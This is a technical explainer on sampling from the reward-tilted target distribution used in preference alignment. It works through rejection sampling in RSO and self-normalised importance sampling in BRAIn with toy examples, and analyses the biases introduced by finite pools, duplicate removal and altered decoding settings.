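# Sampling from a reward-tilted distribution: rejection sampling and self-normalised importance sampling in RSO and BRAIn

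## The target distribution and why it cannot be sampled directly

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a program draws one at random. Much of alignment, the effort to make such models behave as people want, consists of changing those probabilities so that better outputs are more likely. One standard method starts with a model that already writes reasonably well, multiplies each output's probability by a factor that increases with the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is easy to write down but hard to sample from. Two old statistical procedures, rejection sampling and importance sampling, get around this difficulty, though both have drawbacks. The training method RSO, from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, uses rejection sampling,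 and BRAIn, from *BRAIN* (2024) by Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, uses importance sampling.

### Models, rewards and divergence

A language model has a finite vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). Outputs can have any length, so *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a distribution over a countably infinite set of strings. Drawing an output token by token and computing the probability of a given output both take little compute.

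The starting model is the reference model, p(y|x), which is usually pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The score comes from a reward model, a function r(x,y) that returns one number for a prompt x and an output y. That number may represent human preference, or correctness in mathematics and code, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) notes.

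Where it stands for preference, developers train the reward model on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and a network (often the reference model with an extra layer that outputs a single number) learns to score the picked answer higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores with the choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

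exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))].

A one-point lead in reward then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

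The last ingredient is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution π lies from p:

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / p(y|x)].

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ p) is the average of log(π/p) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric, so KL(π ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ π) generally differ.

### The target as the best trade-off

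Training on reward alone would push a model towards whichever single output scores highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model behind, and look for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ p).

Here E_π is the average over outputs drawn from π, and β > 0 is a parameter called the temperature. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model producing outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Someone who fully trusted the reward could dispute the second reason, arguing that the reward should account for variety if it matters and that an assistant should always give its best answer. The first reason is harder to dismiss because trained reward models make mistakes.

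The maximiser has a closed form. Write out the KL term, pull −β to the front, and fold the reward into the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ].

This would be a KL divergence, up to the factor −β, if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values need not sum to one, however, so divide them by their sum. That sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

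and the division produces the tilted distribution,

π*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace the denominator inside the logarithm by Z(x) π*(y|x), which is the same quantity. The KL term is complete:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser. It is also called the optimal policy (in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses actions) or, in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the Gibbs distribution. By the last identity, a model that samples from some other π falls short of the best attainable J by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to treat the whole optimisation as approximate sampling.

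A toy case makes the quantities concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, and β = 1.

| Output | Reference probability p | Reward r | p × exp(r) | Target probability π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 3.428, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. C is slightly more likely than D despite its lower reward, because D's reference probability is a third of C's. On the objective J, the reference model scores 0.75, its average reward with no penalty. A model that always returned D would have a reward of 3 and a penalty of log 20 ≈ 2.996, so it would score about 0.004, far worse than the reference model. The target has an average reward of 1.763 and a divergence of 0.531, so it scores 1.232, which is log Z.

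Temperature moves the target between two extremes:

| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 |
| towards infinity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

At β = 0.1, the probability of D is already 0.9999. Liu and colleagues say β should reflect how much a developer trusts the reward model, with a low value if the model is accurate and robust and a higher one otherwise. In practice, they choose β by performance on validation data.

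### The target as a posterior

Pandey and colleagues arrive at the same distribution by Bayes' rule, with no mention of a penalty. Let G be a variable that equals 1 when an output is good. The reference model plays the part of the prior, the distribution over outputs before any judgement of quality. The evidence is that the output is good. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

p(y|x, G=1) = p(y|x) p(G=1|x,y) / p(G=1|x).

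What remains is to connect p(G=1|x,y) with the reward. In its general form the Bradley-Terry model gives every option a positive "goodness" g and sets the probability of preferring option i to option j at gᵢ/(gᵢ + gⱼ). Pandey and colleagues let p(G=1|x,y) stand in for goodness, and they train the reward model with goodness written as exp(r(x,y)/β). (Their symbol for the temperature is γ.) Hence, for any two outputs,

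p(G=1|x,y′) / p(G=1|x,y) = exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β).

The denominator p(G=1|x) is the sum of p(y′|x) p(G=1|x,y′) over all outputs y′. Divide the top and bottom of the posterior by p(G=1|x,y), and every unknown probability turns into one of these ratios:

p(y|x, G=1) = p(y|x) / Σ_y′ p(y′|x) exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β).

Multiplying top and bottom by exp(r(x,y)/β) yields π*(y|x).

The argument needs only the ratios between the outputs' probabilities of being good, which are all we can learn from comparisons. In the toy case, we can take exp(r − 3) as the probability that an output is good, which gives 0.050 for A, 0.135 for B, 0.368 for C and 1 for D. A random output of the reference model is then good with probability 0.171, and the good outputs are divided among A, B, C and D exactly in the target proportions. Halving all four probabilities of being good would not change those proportions.

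β is a free choice in the penalty derivation, but in the Bayesian derivation it is fixed as the temperature at which the developers fitted the reward to the comparisons. Fitting rewards at temperature 1 and then sampling at β = 0.1 in effect counts one favourable verdict as ten independent ones, because exp(r/0.1) is the tenth power of exp(r). This may be sensible for practical reasons, but Bayes' rule no longer supports it.

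### What is out of reach

To draw from π* directly, one would need either its probabilities or a way of generating it token by token.

Computing the probabilities requires Z(x), a sum over all strings, and the reward model would have to score every string. Capping the length hardly helps, because even a small open model such as Qwen2.5-0.5B has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ different strings of 32 tokens.

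Ordinary language models avoid this explosion because they supply next-token probabilities. The tilted distribution has next-token probabilities as well. Rohatgi and colleagues derive them by adding up π* over all the ways of finishing a prefix. For a prefix s followed by a token t,

π*(t | x, s) = p(t | x, s) × V(x, st) / V(x, s),

where V is the expected future tilt: the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over every way in which the reference model might complete the prefix. For the empty prefix V is simply Z(x), and for most others it is about as hard to compute. Tan and colleagues meet the same obstacle even with a reward that splits neatly into a part for each token. They call the missing factor the future correction, and leaving it out gives the right probabilities only at the final token.

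In the toy case, suppose each output is two tokens long, A and D share a first token, and B and C share another. The reference model picks the first token of A and D with probability 0.55. The expected future tilt is 2.735 after that token and 4.275 after the other, so the target picks it with probability only 0.439. A sampler that drew the first token from the reference model and applied the reward only to the second would produce A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.183, 0.191, 0.259 and 0.367. The usual measure of such an error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each output. Here it is 0.111, which is the difference for the event "A or D". The reference model is further from the target, at a distance of 0.416, because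 it produces C or D with probability 0.2 and the target does so with probability 0.616.

Some methods train a network to estimate V, but small errors can build up along the output, so an estimate that is accurate enough for ten tokens can fail over ten thousand. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with strings of H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a tilt that rules out every string containing c. Suppose the estimate of V is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and is otherwise exact. Generating letter by letter with this estimate gives a total variation distance from the target of at least order ε√H, until the distance reaches a constant level.

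### What can be computed

Compare two outputs that are already in hand. The ratio of their target probabilities is

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] × exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β),

and Z(x) has dropped out. Everything left is cheap: two probabilities from the reference model and two scores from the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, the training method of Rafailov and colleagues, exploits this cancellation to learn from pairs of answers without ever estimating Z(x). Sampling methods exploit it differently. They draw outputs from a distribution that is easy to sample and then correct for having used the wrong one.

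That easy distribution is the proposal, q(y|x). Often it is the reference model itself, though any model will do that can produce every output to which the target gives positive probability. The correction uses the importance weight,

w(y) = π*(y|x) / q(y|x),

which is above 1 for outputs that the proposal produces too rarely and below 1 for those it produces too often. Its average under the proposal is exactly 1. With the reference model as proposal, the weights in the toy case are 0.292 for A, 0.793 for B, 2.155 for C and 5.859 for D. In a real problem nobody knows these numbers, because each contains the unknown Z(x). The ratio of any two is available all the same. When the proposal is the reference model, that ratio is just exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β), so D carries about 20 times the weight of A whatever Z(x) may be. Rejection sampling and self-normalised importance sampling both run on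 such relative weights.

Sampling can still be hard when the relative weights are available. Suppose a sampler can only draw from the reference model and score outputs, and let C be the largest possible importance weight. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a sampler which always gets within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the target needs a number of reward evaluations at least proportional to C. In their proof, the reference model is uniform over strings of bits, a random fraction 10/C of the strings has reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. With β = 1/log C, the reward-1 strings hold about nine tenths of the target's probability. A sampler that makes only C/40 evaluations has at most one chance in four of finding any of them, and if it finds none, its observations are the same as if every reward were 0. C can be very large. In the three-letter example, the string of all a's has weight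 (3/2)^H, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ for a hundred letters.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing candidates from a proposal distribution and accepting each with a probability proportional to its importance weight, so that the accepted ones follow the target distribution. Alignment papers often use the term differently. Liu and colleagues point out that well-known work on learning from human feedback, including Meta's Llama 2 paper, uses it for drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward, or the top few. Keeping only the highest is more clearly called best-of-N.

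Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the rewards, so raising D's reward from 3 to 30 would not change how often it returns D, but would move almost all of the target's probability to D. No choice of N reproduces the target. With N = 7, best-of-N returns D about 30% of the time, close to the target's 29%, but it returns A less than 1% of the time, compared with 15% under the target. As N grows, the probability that best-of-N returns D approaches 1.

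Liu and colleagues treat best-of-N as the limit of their sampler as β goes to zero, and object that it relies on the reward model without any regularisation. This objection is a little too strong for small N, because with N = 1 the procedure is the reference model, and with N = 4 it still returns D less than a fifth of the time. The objection holds for large N, where only the size of the pool limits the effect of the reward model's errors on the output.

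## Accepting and rejecting candidates

Rejection sampling, which goes back to a 1951 paper by John von Neumann, uses relative weights to draw samples from a target distribution. It discards candidates at random, with probabilities based on their weights, so that the remaining candidates follow the target distribution exactly.

### The exact algorithm

Let M, the envelope constant, be a number at least as large as the importance weight w(y) of every output. The algorithm repeats three steps:

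1. Draw a candidate y from the proposal q.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of y.
3. If u is below w(y)/M, accept y and stop. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Since w(y) never exceeds M, the ratio w(y)/M lies between 0 and 1, and step 3 accepts y with exactly that probability. The chance that a single round both draws y and accepts it is therefore

q(y|x) × w(y)/M = π*(y|x)/M.

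A round proposes and accepts a given output y with probability π*(y|x)/M. The target probabilities sum to one over all outputs, so a round accepts some output with probability 1/M. The probability that an accepted output is y is therefore π*(y|x)/M divided by 1/M, which is π*(y|x). Rounds are independent, so the number of earlier rejections doesn't change this probability. On average, the algorithm needs M candidates for each output it accepts.

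The unknown Z(x) is no obstacle here either. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, point out that the test needs only the unnormalised weight Z·w(y) and an upper bound Z·M on it, and Z cancels from their ratio. With the reference model as proposal, the unnormalised weight is exp(r(x,y)/β). Its largest value is exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward of any output the reference model can produce. The acceptance probability becomes

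w(y)/M = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β).

The reference probability p(y|x) has dropped out too, because drawing candidates from the reference model already takes account of it. In the toy case, with β = 1 and r_max = 3, a thousand draws would on average go as follows:

| Output | Draws | Acceptance probability | Acceptances | Share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.050 | 24.9 | 0.146 |
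| B | 300 | 0.135 | 40.6 | 0.238 |
| C | 150 | 0.368 | 55.2 | 0.323 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 50.0 | 0.293 |

The last column is the target. About 171 of the thousand candidates are accepted, so the acceptance rate is 0.171 and M is 5.86. Each candidate's acceptance probability equals its probability of being good in the Bayesian derivation. Rejection sampling carries out that derivation literally. It generates an output, randomly labels it "good" with that probability, and keeps it only if it gets the label.

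### The price of a bound

M need not be the smallest possible bound. Setting r_max to 4 in the toy case divides every acceptance probability by e, which lowers the acceptance rate to 0.063 but keeps the sampler exact. An underestimate does more harm. With r_max set to 2, the formula gives D an acceptance "probability" of 2.72, which the sampler treats as 1. C and D are then equally likely to be accepted when proposed, and D's share of the accepted outputs falls from 0.293 to 0.132. Shin and colleagues call this clipping, because it in effect replaces every weight above M with M. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes the same dilemma for a version that estimates Z from a first batch of candidates. That version loses its guarantee of exactness if M is too low and wastes computation if M is far above the true maximum.

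If a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, r_max = 1 is always a valid upper bound. The sampler then accepts every correct answer and accepts each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). A learned reward model, by contrast, usually has no known maximum.

Even with the tightest possible bound, rejection sampling can need too many candidates to be practical. In the toy case the acceptance rate is 0.363 at β = 2, 0.171 at β = 1 and 0.077 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 0.05, the reference probability of D, as β goes to zero. This limit is as high as 0.05 only because D is fairly common, whereas a real reference model may produce its highest-reward output once in a trillion draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) puts the number of candidates needed at around exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the top of the reward scale. For rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 0.5, that is about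 485 million. This is a worst case, in which nearly all of the reference model's outputs score close to zero. Ordinary prompts may need far fewer candidates, but the exponential dependence on 1/β remains. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that strong alignment, meaning a low temperature, is computationally infeasible for a sampler that accepts or rejects at every step of generation. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also identifies the low acceptance rate as the method's main difficulty.

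### RSO's sampler, line by line

Liu and colleagues don't know r_max and cannot keep drawing until enough candidates pass, so RSO fixes the candidate pool in advance. For each prompt, it draws 64 candidates from the reference model, scores them, and keeps 8.

The scores come from a network that compares two answers and returns the probability ρ that the first is better. To get a reward for a single answer, Liu and colleagues compare it with a baseline answer drawn at random from the reference model, and set r = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). An answer with a 90% chance of beating the baseline has a reward of 2.2. If the network fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a different baseline would shift all 64 rewards by the same amount and leave the acceptance probabilities unchanged. Training doesn't force the network to be that consistent, so the choice of baseline may have some effect.

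Their Algorithm 1, a short Python function, then works like this:

1. Store the candidates and their rewards in a dictionary, a table indexed by the candidate's text. Identical candidates collapse into one entry.
2. Find the highest reward among the candidates still in the table.
3. Go through those candidates in order. For each, draw a new u between 0 and 1, and accept the candidate if u is below exp((r − highest reward)/β).
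4. Stop as soon as there are eight accepted candidates.
5. If a pass ends with fewer than eight, delete the accepted candidates from the table and return to step 2.

The code reverses the test in step 3, using `continue` to skip to the next candidate when u is at or above the threshold. Only candidates that are not skipped reach the line that accepts them. Without `continue`, the program would accept the candidates it should reject, and the best candidate in the table could never be accepted. Liu and colleagues include `continue` in the published version, so the code agrees with the rule in their main text.

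The best remaining candidate always has a threshold of 1, so every pass accepts at least one candidate, and eight passes are always enough if the table holds eight different candidates. Low acceptance rates can therefore no longer stall the sampler. Liu and colleagues observed that sampling and ranking together took less than 10% of total training time.

β interpolates between two familiar procedures. As it goes to infinity, every threshold approaches 1 and the sampler takes the first eight candidates in the table, which are ordinary draws from the reference model apart from the ban on repeats. As it goes to zero, every threshold except the best candidate's approaches 0. Each pass then accepts one candidate, and the eight passes return the top eight of 64. At β = 0.5, the value that Liu and colleagues normally use, a candidate one point below the best survives a given pass with probability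 0.135, and a candidate two points below with probability 0.018.

Their Theorem 1 covers the case of an unlimited pool. As the number of candidates goes to infinity, the theorem states, the algorithm can generate any chosen number of distinct samples from the tilted distribution, with an expected acceptance rate of

E_p[exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)],

where r_max is now the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Before the first acceptance, this is the 1/M of the exact algorithm. The proof is the same as well: multiply the chance of drawing y by the chance of accepting it, then divide by the total. Real pools hold 64 candidates, however, and the word "distinct" causes trouble even in an infinite one.

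### When the pool's maximum is too low

The best candidate in a pool may have a lower reward than the best output the reference model could produce. In the toy case, a pool of eight lacks D with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. C then usually has the highest reward in the pool, in which case the sampler accepts it with probability 1.

When D is missing from the pool, the lower maximum multiplies the acceptance probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor, and none rises above 1, so their relative chances stay the same. The loss comes entirely from the absence of D, which no threshold can repair. A simplified sampler that keeps duplicates, uses the pool's maximum and returns the first candidate it accepts would return D from a pool of eight with probability 0.227 instead of 0.293. With 64 candidates, it misses the target value by only about two parts in a million, because a pool that large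 lacks D less than 4% of the time and nearly always contains a candidate that would be accepted under the true threshold. Rarer outputs are harder to sample than D. An output that the reference model produces once in a thousand draws is missing from 94% of pools of 64, however high its reward.

Statisticians had tried using an observed maximum for M well before language models. Caffo, Booth and Davison (2002), in *Empirical supremum rejection sampling*, start with a low guess for M and raise it whenever a candidate has a larger weight. They compare this sampler with an exact one that receives the same candidates and the same random numbers. For discrete outputs, they prove that the two sequences of accepted values differ in only finitely many places, with probability one. This is because once the output with the largest weight has appeared among the candidates, both samplers use the same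 M and make the same decisions.

The proof also bounds the expected number of differences. If the proposal produces the largest-weight output with probability g, the chance of a difference at the i-th accepted value is at most (1 − g)^(i−1), so the expected number of differences is at most 1/g. In the toy case this is 20, however long the run. If the largest-weight output has a probability of one in a billion, the theorem still holds, but the bound is a billion differences, which is uninformative for a run of a few thousand samples.

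Caffo and colleagues also tested the method on a random effect in a logistic regression, where they could calculate the true maximum and count wrong acceptances. With a well-matched proposal, for which exact sampling accepts over 85% of candidates, the sampler wrongly accepted 10% on average in runs of two candidates and almost none in runs of 100. With a poor proposal, for which exact sampling accepts 2%, it wrongly accepted 77% on average in runs of two and 7% in runs of 100. They recommend the method for large samples and warn that it does not extend to cases that need a single draw from each target.

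RSO is close to the case they warn about. Each prompt has its own target and its own maximum, so nothing learned on one prompt improves the threshold on the next, and eight outputs per prompt is a short run. RSO does improve on a running maximum by scoring all 64 candidates before it accepts any, so even the first is compared with the highest reward in the pool. Later methods have moved further from the exact rule. *Ada-RS* (2026), which builds on RSO, has a version that accepts each candidate according to its reward standardised within the pool, so acceptance depends on the pool's average and spread instead of its maximum.

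### Eight different outputs are not eight independent draws

Independent draws from a distribution can repeat. RSO doesn't allow repeats, so its outputs cannot be independent draws from the target, even with an infinite pool and the true maximum. The proof of Theorem 1 does not account for this. It averages the acceptance probability over all outputs, including those the sampler has already accepted and won't consider again. The argument holds for the first accepted output, but the second follows the target restricted to the remaining outputs. If the first was D, the second is A, B or C with probabilities 0.206, 0.336 and 0.457, whereas an independent second draw would be D again 29% of the time.

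The distortion increases with the number of outputs requested. The following table gives the average share of each output in the toy case when an otherwise exact sampler returns one, two, three or four distinct outputs:

| Outputs requested | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.287 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

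In the last row, the reward has no influence. It also has none in RSO if the number of outputs requested equals the size of the pool, because the sampler then returns the whole pool for any β.

Deleting accepted candidates probably matters very little for real text if the pool is infinite. When the target spreads its probability over millions of long answers, eight independent draws would almost never contain a repeat. With a finite pool it can matter a great deal, because the 64 candidates are then the only possible outputs. Suppose that one candidate has a reward of 3, the other 63 have a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The best candidate carries 86% of the pool's total weight. RSO accepts it in the first pass, and accepts each of the others with a probability of 0.0025. It then deletes the best candidate and recomputes the maximum, which is now 0, so all the remaining candidates pass with certainty.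 The final eight consist of the best candidate, which should make up most of the sample but makes up only an eighth, and seven more or less arbitrary ones.

Banning repeats is defensible for RSO's own purpose, because RSO builds training pairs from the eight outputs, and a pair of identical answers would teach the model nothing. Liu and colleagues present the ban as a gain in efficiency. But anyone who reuses the function to estimate an average under the tilted distribution will get an estimate biased towards the reference model.

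The dictionary in step 1 has a smaller effect of the same sort. If the reference model produces the same answer twenty times among 64 candidates, only the number of copies reflects the answer's high reference probability, and the dictionary reduces the twenty copies to one. Duplicates are rare among long summaries or dialogue turns but often occur among short answers. In the toy case, most pools of 64 shrink to one entry each for A, B, C and D, so A loses the advantage of being ten times as common as D. The function would then fail when asked for eight outputs, because after accepting all four entries it would try to take the maximum of an empty table.

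### Candidates from altered decoding settings

The formula exp((r − r_max)/β) is correct only if the candidates come from the reference model. Liu and colleagues draw theirs with a decoding temperature of 0.7 and top-k of 40. Decoding temperature, which is separate from β, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, making likely tokens even more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Together they define a proposal q. The acceptance rule doesn't correct for the difference between q and p, so the sampler tilts q instead of p.

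Sampling token by token at a temperature of 0.7 generally gives a different distribution from sharpening the reference model over whole outputs, which would make their probabilities proportional to p(y|x) raised to the power 1/0.7. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves this, and *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to the rescaling, which happens at every token instead of once for the whole output. In the two-token version of the toy case, where A and D share a first token and B and C share another, sharpening whole outputs would give A a probability of 0.589, while sampling token by token gives it 0.551.

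With β = 1 and no top-k, the change of decoding temperature has this effect on the target:

| Output | Reference model | Drawn at temperature 0.7 | Intended target | Target actually sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.146 | 0.206 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.313 | 0.238 | 0.318 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.116 | 0.323 | 0.321 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.293 | 0.154 |

The probability of D, the best answer, falls by almost half, and the total variation distance between the last two columns is 0.141. More candidates would not remove this difference, because a pool drawn this way converges to the last column as it grows.

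A developer who always runs the model at a temperature of 0.7 could reasonably treat the altered sampler as the reference model and tilt it. The resulting distribution is a legitimate target, but it differs from the π* in RSO's derivation.

Restoring the missing factor p(y|x)/q(y|x) corrects for decoding temperature and recovers the original target. Candidates are then accepted with probability proportional to [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] × exp(r(x,y)/β). Both p(y|x) and q(y|x) can be computed from the model's next-token probabilities. The correction raises the largest weight, which lowers the acceptance rate from 0.133 to 0.070 in the toy case. The drop is much larger for long outputs because the ratio is a product over tokens, and a factor of 1.1 per token grows to nearly 14,000 over a hundred tokens.

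Importance weights cannot correct for top-k sampling. An output with even one token outside the top 40 has probability zero under q, so it never enters the pool, and computing its weight would require dividing by zero. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability. Its experiments avoid this by turning truncation off and sampling at a temperature of 1. That would also work for RSO, but each pool would contain more poor candidates.

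Some newer training methods still sample with altered decoding settings without correcting for them. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed reinforcement learning software, technical reports and public training recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they drew their training samples, 7 did this, and several frameworks added corrections only in 2026.

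## Weighting candidates instead of rejecting them

Rejection sampling needs an upper bound on the weights and discards most of its candidates. Importance sampling avoids both problems by keeping every candidate and giving it a weight. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) recommends the self-normalised version mainly as a replacement for rejection sampling when the target's normalising constant is unknown and the weights have no upper bound. Alignment with a learned reward model comes close to that case, because Z(x) can't be computed and the highest possible reward is usually unknown.

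### The identity and the missing constant

Let f(y) be any quantity whose average under the target we want. It could be the reward, or a function that is 1 when an output contains an insult and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(y|x) turns an average under the target into an average under the proposal:

E_π*[f(y)] = Σ_y π*(y|x) f(y) = Σ_y q(y|x) [π*(y|x)/q(y|x)] f(y) = E_q[w(y) f(y)].

So we can draw n candidates from q, multiply each f(y) by its weight w(y), and take the ordinary mean. This estimate is unbiased for any n, meaning its average over all the pools we might have drawn equals the true value.

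The trouble is that w(y) contains Z(x). What we can compute is the unnormalised weight v(y) = Z(x) w(y), which Pandey and colleagues write in logarithms:

v(y) = exp( r(x,y)/β + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) ).

The average of v(y) under the proposal is Σ_y p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), which is Z(x), so the pool's mean unnormalised weight is an estimate of the missing constant. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) estimates the constant of a similar target this way while training a model to reason, and compares using 4 sampled answers per problem with using 128. The larger number gave the trained model no clear advantage, but a single estimate from four answers can still be far off.

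Dividing the mean of v(y) f(y) by the mean of v(y) gives self-normalised importance sampling, or SNIS:

estimate = Σᵢ ŵᵢ f(yᵢ), where ŵᵢ = v(yᵢ) / Σⱼ v(yⱼ).

The normalised weights ŵᵢ sum to one, and any constant factor in v cancels. Adding 5 to every reward therefore changes nothing.

As n grows, the mean in the numerator approaches Z(x) E_π*[f(y)] and the mean in the denominator approaches Z(x), so their ratio approaches E_π*[f(y)]. The estimate is therefore consistent, but it is still biased at any finite n because the expectation of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expectations. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that, for strings from language models, the estimate of Z is unbiased but the estimated distribution is only consistent.

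The bias is easiest to see with a single candidate. Its normalised weight is 1 whatever its reward, so the estimate is f(y), which averages to the mean of f under the proposal, with no correction for the reward. In the toy case, with the reference model as proposal and β = 1, the average estimate of D's probability is 0.05 with one candidate, 0.088 with two and 0.194 with eight, against a true value of 0.293.

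### One pool, worked through

When the proposal is the reference model, log p − log q is zero and only the reward remains:

ŵᵢ = exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x,yⱼ)/β).

This is a softmax, the standard function for turning a list of scores into probabilities, applied to the rewards divided by β. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the pool's largest exp(r/β) shows that the normalised weights are RSO's first-pass acceptance probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

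Suppose eight draws from the reference model produce A four times, B twice, and C and D once each. With β = 1:

| Output | Copies | Weight per copy | Total weight | Estimated π* | True π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.108 | 0.146 |
| B | 2 | 2.72 | 5.44 | 0.147 | 0.238 |
| C | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 0.200 | 0.323 |
| D | 1 | 20.09 | 20.09 | 0.544 | 0.293 |

The weights sum to about 36.9. D's weight is correct, but its estimate is nearly twice the true value because D is overrepresented in the pool. The reference model produces D once in twenty draws, so a pool of eight should contain 0.4 copies on average, and this one contains one. A weight corrects for the known difference between target and proposal, but not for chance in the draw. D's overrepresentation also makes the other three estimates too low, since the shares must sum to one.

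A pool of eight contains 0.4 copies of D on average. About two pools in three contain none, so the estimate of D's probability from those pools is zero. If the D in this pool had been a fifth A, the estimates would have been 0.280, 0.305, 0.415 and 0. In a small pool, a rare output with a large weight always either is missing or dominates the estimates.

Knowing Z would not have made the estimates from this pool accurate. With the true weights w, the plain estimates are 0.146, 0.198, 0.269 and 0.732. They are unbiased, but they add up to 1.35, so they cannot be a set of probabilities. Plain importance sampling would estimate the average reward under the target as 2.93, and SNIS estimates it as 2.18. The true value is 1.76.

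Duplicates have to stay in the pool, as in RSO. With one copy of each output, the estimates would become 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, which depend on the rewards alone.

### From a weighted set to a single answer

The eight weighted candidates are enough to estimate averages, such as the expected reward, the probability of an insult, or the gradient of a training objective, which BRAIn uses. But they are not a sample from the target, and picking one at random while ignoring the weights gives an ordinary draw from the reference model. A chatbot has to show its user one answer, and much software requires unweighted samples. Owen notes that carrying weights can be awkward when the simulation is one stage in a longer pipeline.

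Sampling importance resampling (SIR) turns the weighted set into an unweighted draw:

1. Draw n candidates from the proposal.
2. Compute their normalised weights ŵᵢ.
3. Return one candidate, choosing candidate i with probability ŵᵢ.

SIR always returns an output after n draws, so it cannot stall, and it needs no envelope constant. However, its output follows the target only approximately. Further draws from the same pool are also not independent, so a second independent output requires a fresh pool. For example, eight draws from the pool above would return D between four and five times on average, because this pool happened to contain it.

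The extra randomness of step 3 only makes an estimate of an average worse. The weighted pool gives an estimate of 2.18 for the expected reward, whereas a single resampled candidate gives 0, 1, 2 or 3.

### Soft best-of-n is the same rule

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version of best-of-N that draws n answers from the reference model and returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β). These are the SIR probabilities when the proposal is the reference model, so the two procedures are identical. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) and *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) both describe soft best-of-n as a form of importance resampling.

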